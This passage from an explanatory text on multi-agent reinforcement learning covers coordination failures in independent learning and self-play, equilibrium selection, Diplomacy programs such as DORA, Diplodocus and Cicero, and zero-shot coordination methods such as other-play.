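QMIX cannot represent the game exactly either, because it requires the partner's actions to have the same ranking whatever Row does. In this game, the partner's A is better than B when Row plays A (11 against −30), but worse when Row plays B, so more data would not remove the error. QTRAN, one of the methods compared in *Coordination Matters* (2026), relaxes this rule by learning an unrestricted joint value, with added constraints that still let each agent choose for itself. It therefore has to learn the large joint function that factorisation was meant to avoid.

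Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured how much performance such compromises lose in a practical problem. Agents decided when to inspect and repair the four components of a system, and their results were compared with those of a nearly optimal central plan. When the system needed all four components to work, the decentralised methods were on average only 0.3% worse than the plan. When any one working component was enough, they were on average 10.3% worse, and the best method was 6.3% worse. A likely reason is that an agent can look after its own component without considering the others when all are essential, but when one is enough, whether a repair is worthwhile depends on what the other agents are repairing. The learned policies still beat carefully tuned rules of thumb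 in every configuration.

### Correcting old experience and changing the speed of learning

Other remedies keep the agents mostly independent and change how they learn. Foerster and colleagues corrected the replay buffer by giving each stored experience a weight:

$$w = \prod_{j \neq i} \frac{\pi^j_{\text{now}}(a^j \mid s)}{\pi^j_{\text{then}}(a^j \mid s)}$$

This is how likely the others' actions are now, divided by how likely they were at the time. Suppose Row's data on B comes from the early period, when the partner played each action a third of the time, and the partner now plays C 96% of the time and A and B 2% each. Experiences with C get a weight of $0.96 \times 3 = 2.88$, and the rest get $0.02 \times 3 = 0.06$. The weighted average for B is then

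$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big(0.06 \times (-30) + 0.06 \times 7 + 2.88 \times 6\big) = 5.30$$

which is its value against the current partner. Papoudakis and colleagues report that the correction considerably improved independent Q-learning on a StarCraft task.

The correction requires knowing everyone's past and present policies, which is rarely possible outside centralised training. The weights can also be extreme. If five partners had all changed as described above, one experience could have a weight of about 198 and another less than one millionth, so a few heavily weighted samples would dominate the estimate. Even with perfect weights, Row learns only the best response to its current partner, which leads to a payoff of 7 in the climbing game.

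Agents can also learn at different speeds. If one agent updates much more slowly than the rest, the others face an almost fixed environment and can catch up between its changes. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions recent learning rules that use several timescales to track changing teammates. Different learning speeds help with convergence, but slow and fast learners still climb to 7, because each step is a best response to a partner that does not change.

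Hysteretic learning uses two speeds within one agent. It has a large step size for rewards above the current estimate and a small one for rewards below it, so that a partner's mistakes count for less. Suppose the downward step is a tenth of the upward step and the partner acts at random. The estimate for A settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

$$11 - Q = 0.1\,\big[(Q + 30) + (Q - 0)\big]$$

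This gives $Q \approx 6.7$. The same calculation gives about 4.8 for B and 4.2 for C, so Row now prefers A. The partner's estimates for A, B and C are about 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4, so the partner prefers A too, and both players can reach 11.

This optimism is a mistake when bad rewards have nothing to do with the partner. For example, a machine that gives rewards of 11, −30 or 0 at random has an average reward of −6.33, but a hysteretic learner would value it at 6.7, the same as action A. An agent that sees only its own rewards will find it hard to tell an unlucky draw from a partner that is still exploring.

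Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners have more information. In another of their games, two equilibria give a reward of 10, a third gives 2, and some mismatches carry a penalty of 10. Learners that assumed the partner would always make the best matching choice did badly because they could not agree on one of the two good equilibria. Learners that combined this optimism with their observations of the partner reached a good equilibrium every time.

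A more ambitious learner accounts for how its actions will affect what the others learn, which is called opponent shaping.

### Independent learning on StarCraft

In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that independent learning, despite its many theoretical problems, often does well on the benchmark's complex tasks. In these tasks, a team of StarCraft II units fights an enemy team run by the game's built-in AI. A separate agent controls each unit on the learning team and sees only what is near that unit.

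They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard single-agent method that adjusts the policy directly. PPO limits each update by clipping: once the probability of an action has moved about 20% from its previous value, the algorithm gains nothing by moving it further. The table compares median win rates for independent PPO with those that another paper had reported for MAPPO, a version of PPO with a centralised critic, after 10 million training steps:

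| Battle | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor (6 units against 24) | 80% | 0% |
| 6 units against 8 | 60% | 9% |
| 8 units against 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 3 units against 3 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 2 units against 1 | 100% | 100% |

The comparison relies on another group's numbers, but adding a centralised critic to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' own program also made it substantially worse on a selection of hard maps. Independent PPO also beat QMIX on three difficult maps. Without clipping, it did poorly on all six maps they tested, and a lower learning rate did not make up for this. They suggest that clipping prevents occasional disastrous updates, which would also make each agent's behaviour steadier for the others.

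Some features of the benchmark make it easier than the climbing game. The enemy team does not learn, so only teammates cause non-stationarity. The agents also share one set of network parameters, so they are not fully independent. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues think a battle may split a difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones. A unit that attacks the wrong target loses a little time and can correct itself, whereas a player who switches to A alone loses 30 immediately. In a version of Stag Hunt with a penalty for failed cooperation, their independent PPO did suffer from relative overgeneralisation.

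Later tests partly support the result. In *TABX* (2026), a new battle simulator, independent PPO and MAPPO both performed strongly in most scenarios, and independent PPO was ahead in three of them. Among Q-learning methods, however, QMIX generally beat independent learners. The advantage of centralised training therefore depends on the scenario and the underlying algorithm. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) suggests that non-stationarity may be a useful feature of independent PPO.

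StarCraft may also be a poor guide to other tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports that many methods with leading results on StarCraft and simulated football can fall behind standard baselines on fully cooperative tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that independent learning coordinates poorly when tasks are tightly coupled, which fits the results of Bhustali and colleagues. Independent learning seems to work when each agent can improve step by step whatever the others do, but to fail when several agents must change at once.

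### Why AlphaGo escapes

AlphaGo's opponent also changes after every update, so the environment $p^{\pi}$ that it faces is non-stationary too. Using one learner for both players does not by itself avoid the consequences. Suppose a single policy plays both seats of the climbing game without knowing which seat it occupies. B against C then earns 6 or 0 depending on the seat, or 3 on average. Starting from random play, the policy moves to C and stays there, because C against C earns 5 and switching to B would earn only 3. Independent learners do better, with 7.

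AlphaGo avoids this problem because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so the minimax value of each position stays the same when the opponent changes. An old game record may contain bad moves, but the positions in it still have the same true values. In the climbing game, the value of B changes when the partner changes. A Go program also cannot settle on a worse equilibrium, because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value. The learners in the climbing game settle at 7 points per round, 4 fewer than they could get.

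## More than two players, or partly shared interests

In Go, an equilibrium policy is safe against every opponent, including those absent from training. That safety is no longer guaranteed with three or more players, or when two players' interests partly agree. Self-play may still converge, even to a Nash equilibrium, but a player who keeps an equilibrium policy can lose heavily when the others change theirs.

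In most real situations, the participants' interests are partly shared. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an online course, describes virtually all human interactions as mixed-motive, including those within a family or a sports team.

### An equilibrium that does not protect its player

In exact form, the vulnerability that MacQueen and Wright measure is, for player $i$,

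$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} u_i(\pi_i, \sigma)$$

The first term is the player's average payoff when everyone uses the policies $\pi$ from training. The second is its average payoff when it keeps $\pi_i$ and the others switch to the most damaging combination $\sigma$ in the set $\Sigma$. This set contains the opponents the player might plausibly meet, which could be every possible policy or only those that other self-play runs could produce. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy has a vulnerability of 0 even if $\Sigma$ contains every policy.

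Their three-player game Offense-Defense shows how this fails. Player 0 either relaxes or defends. Players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other. An attack takes an amount $\beta$ from player 0 if player 0 is relaxed, and nothing if player 0 defends. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out. But if one of them attacks player 0 while the other attacks it, it loses $\beta$ to the other. The payoffs always add up to zero. When player 0 relaxes, they are:

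| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Player 0 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack each other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 attacks player 0, player 2 attacks player 1 | $-\beta$ | 0 | $\beta$ |
| Both attack player 0 | $-2\beta$ | $\beta$ | $\beta$ |

Suppose self-play ends in the situation in the top row, which is a Nash equilibrium. Player 0 would still earn 0 if it defended, and player 1 would gain nothing by attacking player 0 alone, because it would win $\beta$ from player 0 and lose $\beta$ to player 2. The same is true of player 2. But if players 1 and 2 both switch to attacking player 0, each gains $\beta$ and player 0 loses $2\beta$, so player 0's vulnerability is $2\beta$.

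A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, this protects each player from the other's changes, because any change that hurts one helps the other. With three players, player 1 can lower player 0's payoff by $\beta$ without lowering its own, and players 1 and 2 can gain together from a change that neither would make alone.

Player 0 could have avoided the loss by defending, which always earns 0. But as long as nobody attacks, relaxing earns the same, so training does not favor defending. Random exploration by the other players would fix this weakness, since even rare attacks make defending better. It would not help in a game where defending reduced player 0's reward by more than the rare attacks did on average.

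Self-play can fail with only two players if their interests are partly or fully shared. Suppose two friends want to meet but cannot communicate, and each picks one of two cafés. Each earns 1 if they pick the same café and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the first café is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the second. If one friend learns the first equilibrium and the other learns the second, both earn 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, equilibria are interchangeable, so strategies from two different equilibria still form an equilibrium when paired.

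### Learners that never reach a Nash equilibrium

Self-play may not reach a Nash equilibrium in the first place. If every player uses a no-regret rule, such as regret matching, what their play does approach in every game is a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution $\mu$ over the players' joint actions, such that no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others kept following $\mu$:

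$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[u_i(a)\big] \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a_i'$$

Let $\mu$ be the share of training rounds in which each combination of actions occurred. The right-hand side is player $i$'s average payoff during training, and the left-hand side is what the player would have averaged by always playing $a_i'$. The left-hand side minus the right-hand side is the player's regret for not having done so, which falls towards zero or below.

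Players' actions can be correlated under $\mu$, meaning that one player's action gives information about another's. This correlation can arise without an outside signal because the players all respond to the same history of play, which a policy no longer has once it is taken out of training.

An example in MacQueen and Wright's appendix shows how much players can lose this way. We can read its two players as the merging drivers from the first section. Each driver decides who should go first. If they agree, the one who goes first earns 1 and the other earns 0. If they disagree, both lose 1.

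| | Column: Row goes first | Column: Column goes first |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Row goes first** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Row: Column goes first** | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the drivers take turns, so that Row goes first half the time and Column goes first the other half. Each earns 0.5 on average. If Row always went first, it would earn 1 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 0. If it always gave way, it would average −0.5. The same holds for Column, so taking turns is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

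Now a designer extracts each player's policy, which is to go first half the time. Without a shared history, the two choose independently, and each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time. Row's average is $(1 - 1 - 1 + 0)/4 = -0.25$, and so is Column's. Each earns 0.75 less per round than before, even though both are playing with the partner they trained with. The extracted policies are not an equilibrium either, since Row could earn 0 by always going first.

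In a two-player zero-sum game, correlation cannot help both players, and neither will accept less than the game's value, so the average policies are safe without correlation. A stricter form of regret measures how much better a player would have done by always playing some other action in place of a given one. Learners that keep this regret low reach a correlated equilibrium, but extracting one player's policy from that equilibrium still loses the correlation.

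Correlation among opponents also matters during training. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues proved that a continuous-time version of fictitious play reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium with many players. One of their two practical versions trained a network to imitate the average of all past policies, but the network predicted each player's actions separately, so it did not capture which actions had occurred together. The other version stored past policies and drew all the opponents in a position from the same point in training, which preserved those combinations.

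Calculating a Nash equilibrium directly is also harder outside two-player zero-sum games. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in 2009 that the general problem is among the hardest in a class called PPAD, and most computer scientists expect that these hardest problems have no efficient algorithm. Efficient methods do exist for solving two-player zero-sum games and for finding coarse correlated equilibria.

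### The stag hunt

When a game has several Nash equilibria, learners may reach one of the worse ones. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hunter can catch a hare alone, which is worth 3. Catching a stag takes both hunters and is worth 4 to each, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

Hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag more than three quarters of the time. Against a partner who chooses at random, hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 3. Game theorists therefore call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant, although the stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant. A learner that starts with random play and trains against a copy of itself moves towards hunting hare.

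Starting at the better equilibrium does not solve the problem if the learners are noisy. Suppose that in each round one hunter, chosen at random, reconsiders and picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(u/0.5)$, where $u$ is what the action earns against the partner's current choice. This rule usually picks the better action but sometimes makes a mistake, and costly mistakes are rarer:

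- If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare loses only 1, and does so 12% of the time.
- If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag loses 3, and does so 0.25% of the time.

After a single switch, the pair is about equally likely to end up at either equilibrium, so the hunters leave the stag equilibrium far more often than the hare equilibrium. In the long run, both hunt hare 97.7% of the time and both hunt stag 1.8% of the time, and their average payoff is about 3 instead of 4. Less noise increases the long-run share of hare, but the pair then switches so rarely that a short training run may end at the equilibrium where it began. Garrido-Merchán lists among the general failures of independent learning that, with noise, it selects the risk-dominant equilibrium over the payoff-dominant one.

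In the climbing game, the learners stopped before they reached the best outcome. In the stag hunt, noisy learners that already have the best outcome drift away from it.

### What should a learner aim for?

If an equilibrium can be unsafe, hard to find and worse than another one, it is unclear why a learner should aim for it. Shoham, Powers and Grenager raised this problem in *If Multi-Agent Learning Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2007), arguing that researchers were pursuing several different goals without separating them. Some used learning to calculate equilibria. Others wanted to describe how people learn, or to find learning rules that are in equilibrium with one another. Still others wanted to design a cooperative team, or a single agent that gets as much reward as possible among whatever agents it meets.

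In Go, finding an equilibrium also produces an agent that plays well against unfamiliar opponents, so the two goals hardly need to be distinguished. In Offense-Defense, player 0 has an exact equilibrium policy and still loses $2\beta$. A designer therefore has to specify which other agents the learner will meet and measure its success against them.

Noam Brown, who researches AI for poker and Diplomacy, applied the same point to language models in a 2025 interview with Latent Space. Language models had repeated AlphaGo's first two steps, training on internet text instead of human games and reasoning at length before each answer instead of searching. Brown said it was tempting to expect self-play to provide the last step to superintelligence.

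Brown objected that self-play in Go converges to a minimax policy, which is what a Go player wants but is too defensive to be useful outside two-player zero-sum games. Turning another task into a two-player zero-sum game does not necessarily help. For example, one model could set mathematics problems and be rewarded whenever a second model fails to solve them. The first model could then win by asking for 30-digit multiplications, which were difficult for the models but would teach them nothing interesting. When the interviewer asked what the objective should be instead, Brown said that many people were still thinking about it.

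An agent that always hunts stag earns 0 with a partner who hunts hare, so building agents that always cooperate does not avoid the question. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that companies have financial reasons to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit, as well as friendly.

### Self-play in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy has both complications, with seven players and shifting alliances. Each player controls an early twentieth-century European power. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18 of these centres. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time.

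In Diplomacy, every unit has the same strength, so players advance by supporting each other's moves. Suppose France orders an army from Paris to Burgundy and Germany orders one there from Munich. Neither gets in. If France also orders its unit in Marseille to support the attack, it has two units against one and takes Burgundy. Germany then needs Italy's help to stop France. If Italy moves against Marseille, it cuts off the support, and France's attack fails.

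If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. A player with 10 centres, facing six players with 4 each, scores $100/(100 + 6 \times 16) = 51\%$. The scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3% each. Researchers often use the "no-press" version, in which players cannot send messages and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

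In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. DORA resembles AlphaZero, but AlphaZero's tree search is unsound when players move simultaneously, so DORA looks one turn ahead and uses regret matching to approximate an equilibrium among a small set of candidate moves. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ legal combinations of orders, so a neural network proposes the candidates, and DORA adds promising variations of them.

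In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they wanted beforehand. It scored an average of 78%, after a correction to reduce the effect of luck. It won all 13 games as Austria and most as France, the weaker side. Like KataGo, it was superhuman but exploitable. A program trained solely to beat it won between 86% and 91% of games, depending on DORA's settings.

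In the seven-player game, the team tested one copy of a program among six copies of another. SearchBot, the main comparison, combines a policy learned from human games with search:

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
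| Version trained from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Version trained from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs than DORA did among six SearchBots, so DORA was not simply weak. Each program did well among copies of itself. Even policies from two runs of the same algorithm, differing only in their random seeds, could not play well together. In training, a DORA policy averages 14.3% against its copies. Based on the results between runs, its vulnerability is at least 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the run.

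Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to how support works. Two allies attacking a third player must agree on which unit attacks, which unit supports it, and where. Several choices may work equally well, but only if the allies' orders match exactly. A player who has learned one choice will fail among players who have all learned another. The friends choosing between two cafés have the same problem, but here it comes up in many positions.

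### Anchoring self-play to human behaviour

Brown told Latent Space that he had first approached Diplomacy like poker, by trying to compute an equilibrium and play it. He compared the problem to joining a table where everyone speaks French, where it makes more sense to switch to French than to keep speaking English. The simplest way to learn how people play is to imitate human games, but imitation also copies human mistakes, and programs trained this way are weaker than the players they imitate.

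Starting self-play from human play is not enough either, because self-play gradually moves away from human conventions. The team got the best results from the version trained from human play in the table above only by freezing the network that proposed moves and stopping training early.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, kept the human policy as a permanent anchor. Their method, piKL, looks for an equilibrium of a game with altered payoffs:

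$$\tilde{u}_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is a policy learned by imitating humans, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the player's policy has moved from it. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away. For given policies of the other players, the best choice is

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, \exp\big(Q_i(a)/\lambda\big)$$

where $Q_i(a)$ is the average payoff of action $a$.

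Suppose two plans of attack are worth 0.20 and 0.22, and humans choose the first 95% of the time. piKL chooses the first plan 94% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$, 72% of the time with $\lambda = 0.01$, and almost never with $\lambda = 0.001$. If the second plan were worth 0.30 instead, piKL with $\lambda = 0.01$ would choose it more than 99.9% of the time. So with a moderate $\lambda$, piKL tends to follow human habits when the plans are close in value, but not when the human choice is much worse.

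The values also change, because piKL applies the same rule to every player. A plan that needs an ally's support is worth more if the ally is likely to give it, and human-like allies are more likely to support a plan that humans usually follow. The anchor therefore selects an equilibrium close to human play. The reference policy in Leal's steering experiments also selected an equilibrium, but in those zero-sum games the choice of equilibrium made little difference to the payoff.

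DORA correctly predicted 29.1% of the orders in human games. With $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted them as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation policy. With $\lambda = 0.001$, its average score in a mixed pool of eight programs was 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the same kind of search without an anchor and 7.9% for imitation alone. The gain over unanchored search was small, but both searches considered only moves that the imitation policy proposed.

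*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) then added the anchor to self-play training. Its program, Diplodocus, models players as differing in how closely they follow human habits. When it predicts the other players' moves, it draws a $\lambda$ for each of them at random from a range of values. It chooses its own move with a very low $\lambda$, which lets it play more strongly than the people it models while still predicting humanlike moves from them.

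The team tested four programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six humans, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The ranks are by Elo, among the 43 participants with at least five games:

| Player | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 1 |
| Best-ranked human | 13 | 25% | 2 |
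| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 32 |

The two Diplodocus versions were trained with different ranges of $\lambda$. BRBot learned a best response to the imitation policy. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it had learned to exploit blunders that real players make less often than that policy does. The four programs' scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a Diplodocus version as the strongest player, and all three picked one as the player they would most like to cooperate with.

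The anchor still allowed new strategies. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project's successor, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally an army-based power, mainly as a naval one.

### Cicero and negotiation

In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, and nothing binds them to their promises. Self-play from scratch is even less suitable here, because agents that invent their own way of communicating have no reason to invent English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built Cicero for this version in 2022. It combines a language model with the anchored planning used in Diplodocus. The team trained the language model on human games that contained almost 13 million messages. On each turn, Cicero works as follows:

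1. An imitation model predicts each player's likely moves from the board and from Cicero's conversation with that player. These predictions serve as the anchor.
2. Planning with piKL adjusts the predictions according to what would benefit each player, and chooses a good move for Cicero.
3. The language model writes messages that match the planned moves, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.
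4. Cicero repeats the calculation whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest plan when the turn ends.

In one example, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees and promises to withdraw, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that it will, and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and keeps its armies on the coast. If England agrees only on condition that France abandons two important positions, Cicero keeps its armies where they are, because leaving would make it too vulnerable. Cicero judges a promise by how people usually act after such a message and by whether the other player would gain from breaking it, with no separate lie detector during play.

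Cicero still uses self-play to estimate how good a position is, with a penalty for moving away from human behaviour. Simulating whole conversations during training would have taken an enormous amount of compute, so Cicero instead uses an anchor that covers all the players' moves jointly. Human allies coordinate through messages, so their recorded moves are already correlated. The joint anchor keeps this correlation, which was lost in the merging example because each driver's policy was extracted separately.

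Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It came second among the 19 who played at least five games.

These games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues expect longer negotiations to be harder. Cicero also modeled only how a message would affect moves in the current turn, not how it might build or damage a relationship over the rest of the game.

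In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a general language model to learn an equilibrium policy for Diplomacy. The model outperformed Cicero with 1.5% as much training data, which suggests that general pretraining can replace much of the game-specific data that earlier programs needed.

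## Coordinating with partners not met in training

Take the two friends' choice between cafés and replace the cafés with two buttons, A and B. Both players still earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose one self-play run settles on A and another settles on B. The table shows what each policy earns with each partner:

| | Partner from run 1 | Partner from run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy from run 1** | 1 | 0 |
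| **Policy from run 2** | 0 | 1 |

Each of the two policies gets the highest possible score with its own copy and the lowest with the other policy. Neither training log would show a problem, because self-play only pairs a policy with its own copy. Separate training runs of DORA had the same problem in Diplomacy.

### Conventions and cross-play

A convention is an arbitrary but shared way of acting that works only if the partner follows it too, such as "always press A" or driving on the left. Cross-play tests for mismatched conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs. In a table of scores for every pair of runs, these pairings fill the cells off the diagonal.

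Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building agents that work together the first time they meet, with no chance to adapt. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask which learning method designers should all adopt if they know their agents will interact but cannot agree beforehand on what the agents will do. Car makers, for instance, might all use the same training procedure without sharing the driving policies it produces.

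Unlike zero-shot coordination, ad hoc teamwork does not assume that the agent and its partner were trained by the same method. The partner may be a person or a program trained in a completely different way, and researchers often give the agent some time to learn how the partner behaves. An agent that only works with partners trained by its own method can therefore do well at zero-shot coordination and badly at ad hoc teamwork.

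### Why self-play keeps its habits

Suppose a policy in the button game starts out pressing A 51% of the time. Pressing A then earns 0.51 on average and pressing B earns 0.49, so the next update makes A more likely. This raises the average payoff for A further, and the policy soon presses A every time. In matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to differ, the opponent can exploit the same 51% habit, and the resulting losses push the player back towards 50%.

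*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* describes this as a difference in experience. In a zero-sum game, the learner is rewarded for exploiting its opponent, which is a copy of itself, so the copy has to keep changing and the learner keeps meeting new situations. (KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups shows that this pressure does not lead the learner to every situation.) In a common-payoff game, neither copy gains by leaving a convention that works, so the learner stops meeting new situations. Further training then improves the agent at its own convention without teaching it other agents' conventions.

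### How much agents lose with strangers

Lanctot and colleagues proposed a general measure of this problem in the 2017 paper that introduced policy-space response oracles. They trained independent learners several times on the same game, changing only the random seed, and then paired players from different runs. If $\bar{D}$ is the average reward on the diagonal of the resulting table and $\bar{O}$ is the average off the diagonal, the proportional loss is

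$$\frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

Lanctot and colleagues named the effect joint-policy correlation, because a large loss means each policy depends heavily on the particular partner it trained with. The two runs in the button game have a loss of 100%. In their experiments, losses were large in simple games of laser tag and almost zero in games that required little coordination.

The most common testing ground is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play cards in order from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the game as a benchmark with two tasks: learning a policy for all players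 through self-play, and playing with unknown partners after only a few games together.

The self-play task is nearly solved. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports that one program, SPARTA, averages 24.61 points. To test cross-play, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies but 2.52 with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

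The size of the loss depends on how much the runs differ. Hu and colleagues also used a published self-play agent that scored 23.99 with a copy of itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in random seed.

The problem can also appear without hidden cards. In Overcooked, a video game, two cooks share a kitchen that both can see and try to deliver as many dishes as possible. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) describes a simplified version in which agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves but drastically worse when paired with a model of a human player. The researchers trained the human model to imitate recorded games and kept its data separate from the data they used for training. An agent used to playing with a copy that always leaves onions on one counter might wait there for onions that a person never brings.

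### Other-play: removing arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, trains agents to avoid choices that a stranger could not predict. Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they earn 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play picks one of the nine because they pay more. But nothing distinguishes those nine from one another, so two strangers trained this way match only one time in nine and average 0.11. Other-play picks the tenth lever, which both players can single out, and earns 0.9 every time.

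Self-play maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, the average shared reward when the players follow policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$. Other-play instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. The partner's policy is relabelled by a random $\phi$ before the two play. Reshuffling the nine equal levers can turn "pull lever 3" into "pull" any of the nine, so that policy earns 1/9 on average. Reshuffling does not affect "pull the 0.9 lever".

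Hanabi's symmetries are the ways of swapping its colours, so each copy of the agent gets its own random relabelling of the colours at the start of every training game. Cards that look red to one copy may look blue to the other. A rule such as "a red hint means play your first card" then fails during training, and the copies have to find signals that do not depend on a particular colour.

| Training method | Score with own copy | Score with the other agents | Loss |
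|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 89% |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 36% |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 27% |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 8% |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable. Hu and colleagues think it helps because it encourages agents to act on the literal meaning of hints.

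The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players knew Hanabi but were not experts, and they knew nothing about either agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting the points they had when the game ended. With the other-play agent, 45% of games ended with a third wrong play, compared with 85% with the self-play agent. The test was small, but the researchers could compare the agents on the same shuffles of the deck, and other-play did better in 15 of 20 cases and worse in 3.

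Other-play requires the designer to list the game's symmetries in advance, and it removes only the conventions that those symmetries disrupt. Two agents can still agree that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", because this rule treats all colours alike. One of Hu and colleagues' agents learned this rule and played poorly with the others.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a cleaner example. Two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds, and they lose 1 point when their choices differ. Both have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch in the second. Other-play rates these two policies equally because relabelling the levers changes neither. But an agent that repeats and an agent that switches will mismatch in the second round whenever they matched in the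 first.

The button game is even harder. A partner with randomly relabelled buttons matches a policy half the time, no matter how the policy divides its presses between A and B, so every policy scores 0.5.

### Off-belief learning: not reading meaning into actions

Off-belief learning needs no list of symmetries. It changes how agents interpret one another's actions, which is easiest to see in a small game called Cat & Dog. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, describe a version in which Alice can see whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob can't. Alice has three options:

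- End the game, for a shared reward of 1.
- Remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal, at a cost of 5.
- Turn a light on or leave it off, for free.

If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, which earns 10 if correct and loses 10 if wrong, or stop and earn 0.5.

Agents trained by self-play learn to use the light as a code and earn 10. But "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, and agents with opposite codes lose 10 when paired. If half of all training runs settle on each code, the average score in cross-play is 0. Removing the wall instead earns $10 - 5 = 5$ with any sensible partner.

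Off-belief learning works as follows:

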